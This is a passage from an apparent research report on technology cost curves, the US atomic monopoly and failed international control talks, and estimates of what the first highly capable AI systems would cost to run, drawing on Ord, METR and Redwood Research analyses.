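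*Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) similarly distinguishes "lumpy" technologies, which have large indivisible units, from "granular" ones, which have small modular units, and reports that the granular ones have higher learning rates. The Falcon 9 suggests that a large product can get some of this benefit if its maker assembles it from many copies of one part. A weakness of both schemes is that someone who already knows which technologies became cheap could classify them to match. Malhotra and Schmidt acknowledge that researchers measure complexity and customisation in several ways and do not fully understand how the methods differ.

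*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers a mechanism based on a model of a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component alters the costs of *d* components (itself and *d* − 1 others). An engineer picks a component at random and tries a change, which gives every affected component a new random cost. The engineer keeps the change only if it lowers the total cost of the affected components.

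Improvement is slow when changing one component of a technology also changes others, because a gain in one place usually comes with a loss in another. Suppose each component's cost is a tenth of its possible maximum, and a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and that maximum. If a change affects only one component, one attempt in ten lowers its cost. If it affects two, one attempt in 50 lowers their combined cost. With three, it is about one in 220.

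Over many attempts, costs in the model follow Wright's law with an exponent of 1/(γ*d*), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by half when *d* is 1, by about 20% when *d* is 3, and by only 7% when *d* is 10. The total number of components does not affect this long-run rate. If some components have more links than others, the slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost, and the whole technology then improves in rare jumps. The history of launch prices resembles this pattern, but it is weak evidence for the model because it includes only one jump.

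In this model costs can never rise, because the engineer rejects any change that would raise them. Complexity can explain why reactors did not get much cheaper, but something else must have made them more expensive.

Low volume is only a partial explanation. It clearly hurt the Shuttle and the L-1011, but the United States built more than a hundred reactors and their costs kept rising. How often the same people build the same thing seems to matter more. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that experience significantly reduced construction costs only when the same firm had managed the building of the same model before. This is consistent with the rising costs of standard American designs, since many different firms built those plants, on different sites, while the rules were changing. Any learning would have been too small to offset the other cost increases.

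Safety rules raised the cost of nuclear plants, both by requiring more concrete and by disrupting construction. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, American crews installed steel and concrete in nuclear plants much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. When rules change during construction, builders have to redo finished work and engineers have to keep redrawing plans. But the accident can't explain everything. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it, and French costs rose under a much steadier regulator.

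The price of raw materials limits how far some costs can fall. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity* found that the price of coal had fluctuated for over a century without a lasting decline, so better power stations could lower the cost of electricity only so far. This limit was not what kept costs high in the three cases here. Propellant makes up less than 1% of the price of a Falcon 9 launch, and in reactor containments, the labour of placing steel bars costs so much that it would remain the main place to save even if the steel for the vessel were free.

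Weak competition also explains less than one might expect, at least about production costs. South Korea's nuclear industry is a monopoly and may have the best cost record of all. Lockheed competed fiercely with McDonnell-Douglas, whose DC-10 was very similar to Lockheed's own aircraft, and Benkard argues that such rivalry pushes aircraft makers into offering too many variants, which raises costs. Competition has more influence on how much of a saving reaches the buyer. SpaceX's advertised price had risen to $67 million by 2022, after it had learned to reuse its boosters many times. Adjusted for inflation, the price had fallen slightly, but reuse had presumably cut SpaceX's own costs by much more.

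### Why solar modules got cheap

Solar modules have almost every characteristic that reactors lack, and researchers have traced their fall in unusual detail. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the cost of a module at $29.07 a watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. They wrote the cost per watt as an equation:

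cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (power of the module × share of units without faults).

Module efficiency, the share of sunlight that a solar module turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 15.2%. This accounted for almost a quarter of the fall in cost per watt, more than any other variable. Higher efficiency has a large effect because it spreads every other cost over more watts.

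Engineers can get round a raw-material floor by using less of the material, as they did with silicon in solar panels. Wafers became thinner, from 0.5 to 0.18 millimetres, and factories wasted less silicon. Together with better efficiency and fewer faulty units, this cut the silicon needed for each watt about 15-fold. The price of a kilogram also fell nearly fivefold, so silicon's cost per watt dropped by a factor of more than 70.

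Factories also grew, with a typical plant's output rising from about 17,000 modules a year in 1980 to 3.35 million in 2012. Kavlak and colleagues assume that labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment costs per module are proportional to plant size raised to the power −0.27, so growth in size alone would cut those costs to about a quarter.

They also grouped the changes by the kind of activity that caused them. Research and development contributed the most to the fall in cost over the whole period. After 2001 economies of scale came close, and learning by doing on the factory floor contributed less than either. Sales still mattered, because a growing market paid for private research and bigger factories. As in the wartime factories, a cap on output would only partly slow the fall. It would remove the economies of scale and some of the money for research, but laboratories could keep finding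 cheaper methods without selling anything.

### A checklist, applied to AI

The cases suggest the following signs. They come from a few technologies, several of which researchers chose for their unusual costs, so they are better for spotting likely obstacles than for forecasting how fast costs will change.

| Feature | Points to a fast fall | Points to a slow fall or a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Small, identical, made in a factory | Large, built on site, adapted to each customer |
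| Links between parts | Engineers can improve one part alone | A change to one part forces changes to many |
| Trials | Quick and cheap | Each one needs a full-size unit |
| Output | High and steady | Low, or stop-start |
| Design and rules | Stable while production runs | Changing during construction |
| Know-how | Stored in machines, software and documents | Held by workers who may leave |
| Main inputs | Makers can use less of them | Essential, with no lasting fall in price |
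| Competition (affects price more than cost) | Several sellers of much the same thing | One seller |

Model software and inference have nearly all the features in the middle column. The same model file serves millions of requests, so the units are tiny and identical. Engineers can try a faster way of running the model within hours, measure the result and copy the improvement to every machine. The parts of a model depend heavily on one another, which should slow improvement in McNerney and colleagues' account, but cheap trials make up for a low success rate. Most of the know-how is in code, so it isn't lost when staff leave. New models could cause setbacks, as Lockheed's new variants did, because some of the tuning for an old model will not suit the next. This would raise costs more at the frontier than for a fixed capability, because the old model and its tuning still exist.

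Data centres, chip plants and power supply look more like the right-hand column. They are large and need land, permits and grid connections, and a late transformer can delay the opening of a finished building. They are still better placed than reactors to get cheaper, because a data centre consists mostly of identical racks and a builder can repeat the same hall many times.

Expensive factories can make cheap products. Each generation of chip plant has cost more than the last, yet transistors were among the products whose cost fell fastest, because output per plant grew much faster than the plant's price. Slow construction of chip plants does little to stop the computing needed for a given task from shrinking, but it limits how many copies of an AI system can run at once. While demand for chips exceeds supply, their owners can charge more for their use than the chips cost to make and run.

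## How long did first makers stay ahead, and was the time used for oversight?

A falling unit cost closes the price gap, but the access gap lasts until someone outside the first maker's control also has the product. In ordinary markets that usually means waiting for a competitor, and the wait has become much shorter. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between commercial launch and the first entry of competitors for 46 major American product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

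They attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which eroded the first maker's cost advantage. Growing markets also made entry more attractive. The 46 products span a century, so each period's average rests on few cases, but a tenfold change is unlikely to be due to chance. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of research on early entrants, also finds that rivals now seem to respond faster, both with imitations and with substitutes.

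The 3.4 years is only a rough guide to the access gap. The count starts when a product goes on sale, but an AI developer can use a model internally for months before that. It ends when competitors start to enter the market, and they may guard the product as closely as the first maker did.

### What it costs to imitate

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of imitation costs, which Mansfield summarises in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They studied 48 products recently introduced by firms chosen more or less at random from the major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take. They counted all imitation costs from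 applied research to the factory and the marketing launch, and measured the time from the start of the imitator's research to the day its version went on sale.

On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. Costs varied widely, and for about half the products imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original work. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that no patent disclosed. Patents gave limited protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the patented successful products within four years, and firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11% (about 30% for drugs).

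A time ratio of 0.70 gives the first maker a lead of 70% of its development time only if the rival starts on launch day. For a product that takes five years to develop and three and a half to imitate, that lead is three and a half years. If the rival started two years before launch, because it was already working on something similar, the lead is eighteen months. The second case is much closer to AI, where several companies are always training their next model at the same time.

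Mansfield and his colleagues counted only legal imitation, in which the rival did its own development and paid for its own plant. Someone who steals a model's weights skips the development.

### Why the first atomic bombs were scarce

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is the closest precedent for a dangerous capability that its owner tried to withhold. It lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

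The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. More than four-fifths of that went to two sites that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford, in Washington State, cost $390 million. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4% of the total.

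The material was expensive because only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that works in a bomb. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a tiny difference in mass, in some of the largest factories ever built. Plutonium was easier to produce, because a reactor makes it out of the common isotope and chemists can then extract it. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

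A fifth atomic bomb cost far less than the average of the first four, because about two-thirds of the spending up to August 1945 paid for construction. Brookings divides that spending by the four devices that existed by then and gets $5 billion each, in 1996 dollars, which is a poor measure of unit cost. Once the plants were running, the number of bombs depended mainly on how much material they produced.

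The United States had very few bombs at first. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years. Both series show a small arsenal until 1947 and then rapid growth, as engineers fixed problems with the Hanford reactors and tested better designs. An extract on CrimeReads from a book about President Truman describes a briefing on those tests, where he learned that the country would have more bombs and more powerful ones. The scarcity of bombs was therefore already ending in 1948, a year before the monopoly ended.

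Few people knew the size of the American nuclear stockpile at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the country's nuclear weapons under civilian control. He asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The government had time while bombs were scarce, but most of the people who might have overseen the weapons couldn't tell how much of that time had passed, because the stockpile's size was secret.

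### Nobody knew how long the monopoly would last

American officials had to plan without knowing when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces the official intelligence estimates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected first Soviet bomb | Source |
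|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 | Gordin |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the work was secret | Gordin |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | About 1947 | Gordin |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | Gordin |
| US intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | Steury |
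| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 | Gordin |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | Steury |

The CIA circulated its last estimate five days before the Soviet test. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build an atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, was one of the few people to get the timing right. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that he thought three years might be enough.

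People with more secret information tended to guess that the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust he had helped set up controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had seen how much industry a bomb needed. Gordin confirms that the uranium shortage and the ruined Soviet economy slowed the Soviet project most. But few people had ever prospected for uranium, because before the war it was mainly used as a yellow pigment, and there turned out to be plenty of it. Groves also based his estimate on what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances, but Stalin was willing to put the bomb ahead of everything else his impoverished population needed.

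The CIA's analysts made a similar mistake and had evidence that should have led them to correct it. In early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were large enough to suggest that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of it a month. The analysts disregarded this evidence because, according to pre-war geological surveys, the Soviets did not have that much uranium. Steury remarks that the analysts' estimates became more precise but less accurate over time.

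Gordin also finds that forecasters rarely said which milestone they were forecasting. "Five years" might have meant five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable arsenal. People who forecast five years in 1945 were still forecasting five years in 1949.

### What governments did with the time

In September 1944, before the atomic bomb existed, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years and that too much secrecy could start an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace what came of this and similar warnings.

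Work on a detailed plan began in January 1946, when the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished in March. They concluded that inspectors could never be sure of catching a country that cheated if it ran its own plants. So they proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with a military use. It would spread its plants across many countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages once the authority existed.

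The scheme had a technical flaw that its drafters did not know about. The authority was to supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon, but no such fuel is possible.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. The version that Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 differed in several ways:

- No country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for a violation, and punishment might include atomic attack.
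- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources.
- Private companies would keep the mines and refineries, under licence or inspection.

The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Liminal 1946* (2013) that people like Oppenheimer deeply resented the changes and thought the changes were causing the plan to fail. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the opening survey as a hidden American veto, because the Soviets would have had to reveal secrets while the United States had given up almost nothing and could still withdraw.

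The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied five days later with the steps in the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at that point. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The two sides disagreed mainly about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. In each case, the side that moved first would have been badly exposed if the other had broken its word. In the final vote, in December 1946, ten countries voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

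Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even without Baruch's changes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two powers' interests clashed all over the world. By the middle of 1946 the American government had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets were doing the same, while also trying to learn about the American programme. Neither country slowed its bomb work during the talks. Historians know less about Soviet thinking than American, so this conclusion is uncertain, but nothing in this record suggests that the original plan would have persuaded Stalin to stop work on the bomb.

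The American government did better with measures that needed nobody else's agreement. Senators introduced a bill for civilian control of atomic energy in December 1945, and Congress sent it to Truman the following July. The government also built a system to detect foreign tests from radioactive traces in the air. The National Security Archive records that the Soviet test set off the system's 112th alert, and that the previous 111 had natural causes such as earthquakes. Within a month of the test, Truman could announce that the monopoly was over. Most of the remaining effort went into making more bombs. The American arsenal grew more than tenfold in the 32 months between the failed vote and the end of the monopoly.

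### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to build an atomic bomb, longer than the three and a half years the Americans had taken, because it had to find the ore and build the industry. It needed this long even though its spies had obtained a great deal from the Manhattan Project, including the idea of using plutonium and the fact that a reactor could run on natural uranium. Gordin notes that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. In Mansfield's terms, the bomb is one of the minority of products that take at least as long to imitate as to invent.

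For decades, any country that wanted a nuclear bomb first had to pay for plants to make fissile material, and the expense was a major barrier. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By 1961 the United States had more than 22,000 nuclear weapons, and only three other countries had tested any. This barrier weakened over time. Ord reports that small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work after the war, and that these separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods.

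With AI, the file that a thief copies is the finished product. The closest equivalent to fissile material is the chips needed to run it, but a lack of chips would hold a thief back only if each copy needed a great deal of computing. Chips are also much harder to monopolize than uranium was in 1945, because businesses everywhere already own them and the same chip can run different models. Tight control of chips would disrupt far more ordinary industry than control of uranium did.

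Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development. Nobody has an equivalent of air sampling that would reveal a rival's new model. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, but no similar limit is in sight for AI. Two differences make control easier. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and were less completely opposed.

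The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had also shown everyone what the bomb could do. Ord hopes that, if advanced AI is expensive at first, world leaders will see the first systems demonstrated in time to act. The demonstration in 1945 was far more vivid, and it drew attention to proposals that would normally have seemed hopelessly radical, such as handing the bomb to an international body. The United States still reached no agreement, although it had four years and only one serious rival to bargain with.

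We can't judge from one failed negotiation how likely the next is to fail, especially since the start of the Cold War was an unusually bad time to try. The dates are more useful because they show how long each step took when governments treated the matter as urgent. The consultants wrote a detailed plan in about two months, Congress passed a law in about seven, and Baruch gave his speech ten months after Hiroshima. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by roughly a year. If outsiders could obtain a dangerous AI capability that soon, a government working as fast as Congress did then could pass a law of its own, but international talks would have barely begun.

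## Would the first highly capable AI be expensive to run?

The first copy of an AI model costs no more to run than the thousandth, so the first highly capable system will be expensive to run only if every copy needs a great deal of computing. That depends on how much computing the developer has when the system first works, and on whether the system's ability comes from computing done once, during training, or from computing that must be repeated for every task.

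### Hardware limits and software limits

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, took up a common argument for expecting human-level AI before 2060. Computers more powerful than the human brain would be cheap within a few decades, and once they were, somebody would write the software within about twenty years. ("Singularity" is a name for the runaway progress that some people expect to follow.)

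The second step is the weak one. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's conference talk, noted that since 1970 computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. New algorithms depend on rare ideas and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't replace 1,000 people working for ten.

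Shulman and Sandberg then asked what the world would look like when the first human-level AI ran. If hardware is the limit, researchers already know roughly what to build and are waiting for enough computing power. They will build the AI as soon as they can barely afford it, on one of the largest machines. They will have little computing power left for a second copy, so further growth has to wait for more hardware.

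If software is the limit, computers become powerful enough years before anyone finds the right method. By then there is far more hardware than one copy needs, so the hardware's owners can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. This spare computing power is called a hardware overhang. Sandberg concluded that an early AI would probably bring gradual change and a late one sudden change, and he found it hard to argue coherently that a late AI would bring gradual change. He thought sudden change was the dangerous case, because people would have little time to make the systems safe and strong incentives to skip that work.

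Only the hardware-limited case includes a period when the AI is expensive to run, and modern AI does not fit that case neatly. The argument treats the computing power an AI needs as a single quantity, but training a modern system takes far more than running a copy of it. A developer may need every chip it can afford to train a model. Once training ends, those chips are idle and form a hardware overhang.

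### How many copies the training chips can run

A rough calculation gives the size of that overhang. Suppose a model has *N* parameters and its developer trains it on *D* tokens of text over *T* seconds. To generate one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2*N* operations. Training takes about 6*N* operations per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as long as the first pass. The whole training run therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, and the cluster of chips must be able to do 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Set to work generating text, the same cluster produces

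(6*ND*/*T*) ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*/*T* tokens a second.

The size of the model cancels out. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much computing for each token it generates, but it also needed ten times as many chips to train on the same text in the same time. Only the factor of three remains, so in any given period the cluster can generate three times as many tokens as it could be used to train on.

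A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) can then generate about 5 million tokens a second. That is enough to run about 500,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, about three times as fast as a person talks. The copies can run around the clock, so if each did as much per hour as a person, together they would do the work of about two million people on a 40-hour week.

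Such copies would also be cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens written by its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. At that price, a copy that writes 10 tokens a second costs 54 cents an hour.

The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly that chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Training processes large batches of text in parallel, but a model generates text one token at a time, and the chips must fetch its parameters from memory for each token. Operators serve many users with each fetch, but the chips still spend much of their time waiting. If they did only a fifth as much useful work as in training, the cluster could run 100,000 copies. The formula also ignores the computation needed to read long documents and the extra computation each token needs as the preceding text gets longer.

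Other omissions make the estimate too low. A leading company has chips outside its training cluster, and Ord notes in his Forethought essay that commercial developers apparently use more computing to serve customers than to train models. To make models cheap to run, companies also train smaller ones on more text than would be ideal if training were the only expense, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. This raises *D* in the formula, and so the number of copies.

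Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the developer can run 50,000 copies on the first day, far more than the single machine of the hardware-limited case. This matters a great deal if the copies can do AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) expect that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

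### Paying for ability with every task

The calculation so far assumes that 10 tokens a second is enough for human-level work. Ord argues that the first systems to reach that level may depend on inference scaling, which means having a model reason for longer or try each task many times. If that takes 100 times as much computing per task, the cluster can run 5,000 copies instead of 500,000.

Ord adds in his later report that one could equally think of this as the same number of copies, each working 100 times more slowly. Dario Amodei expected copies of a leading model to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A hundredfold increase in computing per task would slow them to between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

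A hundredfold increase in computing also raises the cost from 54 cents an hour to $54. That is more than many people earn but less than the $120 an hour Ord gives for a software engineer. The system would need over 220 times its original computing to cost more than the engineer. Inference scaling can therefore push the cost of the first human-level systems above human wages, as Ord says, but for well-paid work this requires hundreds of times more computing or a model that was already expensive per token.

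Multipliers that large have occurred. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles at the highest setting, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Ord calculated that the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, at a cost of about $30,000. Ord's ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in about four minutes. At an engineer's rate, that time would cost $8, which makes the AI thousands of times more expensive than a person.

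A developer might accept such costs because heavy inference is a substitute for a larger training run. MIRI estimates that to make up for a tenfold smaller training run, a developer has to spend about 25 times as much on inference. A larger run also makes each answer more expensive, because it usually produces a bigger model. Ord estimates that ten times as much training roughly triples the cost per answer. By these figures, an ability costs roughly eight times as much per task if it comes from long reasoning than if it comes from more training, but the developer can have it now, without first building a cluster ten times as large.

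This substitution has limits. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives the example of AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, in a review of ways to measure AI agents. AlphaCode solved almost none of its test problems in one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, so roughly doubling its success rate took a thousand times as many attempts. Repeated attempts also depend on a way to recognise a correct answer. Without an automatic check, results from the usual methods of picking the best answer stop improving after several hundred attempts.

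### When the extra computing goes into training

A developer can also use expensive inference to train the next model, which reverses the effect on running costs. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its neural network could suggest a move after processing the board once. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made the program play much better but also made it much more expensive to run. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so that it learned to suggest in one pass the kind of move that had previously taken a long search. DeepMind repeated this process with each improved network.

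After 40 days and 29 million games, the network with search had a rating of about 5,185, while the world's best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. DeepMind had used a lot of computation on search during training, but afterwards the network only had to evaluate the board once per move to play at that level.

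A developer could do something similar with a language model by having the slow, expensive version solve many problems, keeping the good solutions, and training the next model to reach them with less reasoning. The first system outsiders saw would then be cheap to run. The extra training would also increase the overhang, because doing twice as much computing in the same 100 days requires a cluster twice as large. In the earlier example, that cluster could run a million copies.

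Ord considers this a plausible route to much more capable language models, but he says it is not at all clear that it would work. It might soon stop yielding gains, or need a larger model at each step. There is also evidence that some of the new training makes models more expensive to run. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much computing on reinforcement learning as on the earlier stage of training. Epoch AI disputes much of Ord's case but agrees that such training helps in large part by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Users who want the new ability must pay for those outputs.

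Developers are using both approaches, so we can't predict from the theory alone what the first human-level systems will cost. Records of what existing systems cost are more informative.

### What AI agents charge for an hour's work

METR's best-known measure of an AI agent is its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined the cost of reaching those horizons. He divided the AI's cost for a task by the hours a person would need, so an AI that spends $50 on a task that would take a person two hours costs $25 an hour, however long the AI takes.

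METR had published a chart of how each model's time horizon grew as its budget per task went up. For human engineers the line is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves climb steeply and then flatten, so a model that is cheap on shorter tasks can become very expensive near the limit of its ability. Ord read these hourly costs off the chart:

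| | At a cheaper point on the curve | Near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | About $120 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest and near their limits. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they kept rising, the best AI would be impractically expensive when it first managed each new length of task, and users would have to wait for the price to fall. He also warned against relying on the comparison with wages. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older one, o1, and he suspected the true costs were several times lower.

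In March 2026 Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a reanalysis of METR's data that reached the opposite conclusion. Redwood calculated the cost of each run by multiplying its token count by list prices, then divided that by what a person would have cost. For each model, it looked at successful runs on tasks close in length to the model's time horizon. The best current models did these tasks for about 3% of the human cost, and the ratio had not risen as models improved. Among successful runs, longer tasks did not have higher ratios than shorter ones.

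Redwood also tested whether progress depended on rising budgets. It counted a run as a success only if the model finished the task and stayed under a cost cap, then recalculated the time horizons. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no cap or a cap of a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of what a human would cost. The strictest caps excluded some models entirely, but enough recent models stayed under them that the trend barely changed.

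### Why the two estimates disagree

Much of the gap comes from using the most a model may spend on a task instead of what it actually spends. Ord took that maximum from METR's chart and divided it by the model's time horizon. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of many lengths, so successes on four-hour tasks can raise a model's horizon from one hour to an hour and a half. The budget has to be large enough to cover those four-hour tasks, but Ord's method divides it by the shorter time. In Redwood's data, GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but the median cost when it succeeded at tasks of that length was $1.29.

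Prices account for some of the rest. When Redwood applied a simplified version of Ord's method to its own price data, it got between $5 and $59 an hour. That is far above the costs it measured directly but still below a human engineer's $120. Ord's upward trend is weak evidence because it relied largely on o3 and GPT-5, the models whose prices METR had estimated.

Redwood's figure is biased in the other direction. Models are more likely to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length, so the median successful run understates the cost of an average task. Redwood checked this by including failed runs. The ratio hardly changed for most models, but it rose for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. Redwood also had only a total token count for most runs, so it assumed that half the tokens were input and half were output.

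Neither analysis includes the customer's cost of checking an agent's work and redoing what it got wrong, which for some jobs would exceed the computing bill. Both also use models that companies were selling or about to sell. A developer has little reason to sell a system that costs ten times as much as the people it would replace, so neither dataset would include an expensive system that a company ran only internally.

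For everyday software work, Redwood's method is the better guide to what users pay, because it counts actual spending. Even if its 3% figure were ten times too low, the AI would still be cheaper than the engineer. Ord's figures are more useful for showing that the last stretch of a model's ability costs far more than the rest.

### Which abilities would start out expensive

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons an AI's computing bill might grow. The first is that the AI takes on longer jobs. A job twice as long naturally uses about twice as much computing, just as a person would charge for twice as many hours, so the AI's cost relative to a person's stays the same. That ratio rises only in the second case, when a developer pushes a model beyond what it can do easily. Greenblatt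 suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, though his charts illustrated the idea with invented data. He thought the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably partly an exception.

He also gives an example of how quickly costs might rise when a developer pushes a model past its usual limit, in which a task twice as long takes eight times as much computing. The human cost would only double, so each doubling of task length would multiply the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four. A model that starts at 3% of the human cost would reach 12% on tasks twice as long as its usual limit, 48% on tasks four times as long and 192% on tasks eight times as long. If its usual limit were four hours, it would cost more than a person on anything longer than about 23 hours. An ability would therefore exist in an expensive form, but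 only for tasks well beyond what the model normally does.

Some abilities may never be expensive, because an old model can't do the task on any budget and the next one does it for a few dollars. METR quotes a study by McFadyen and colleagues (2026), which found that newer models improved mainly by doing more kinds of task and doing them more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient.

Spending more on running an AI helps most when a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) considered software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It tentatively estimated that the AI models on sale that March could complete half of the jobs that take a person somewhere between a month and several years, given a budget equal to what a person would cost.

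AI was less cost-competitive at open-ended research. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an AI agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. In July 2026 it applied this measure to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, six AI models had up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that people had already refined many times. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human engineers needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so above $3,300 it was better to hire a person. Newer models have probably raised that limit.

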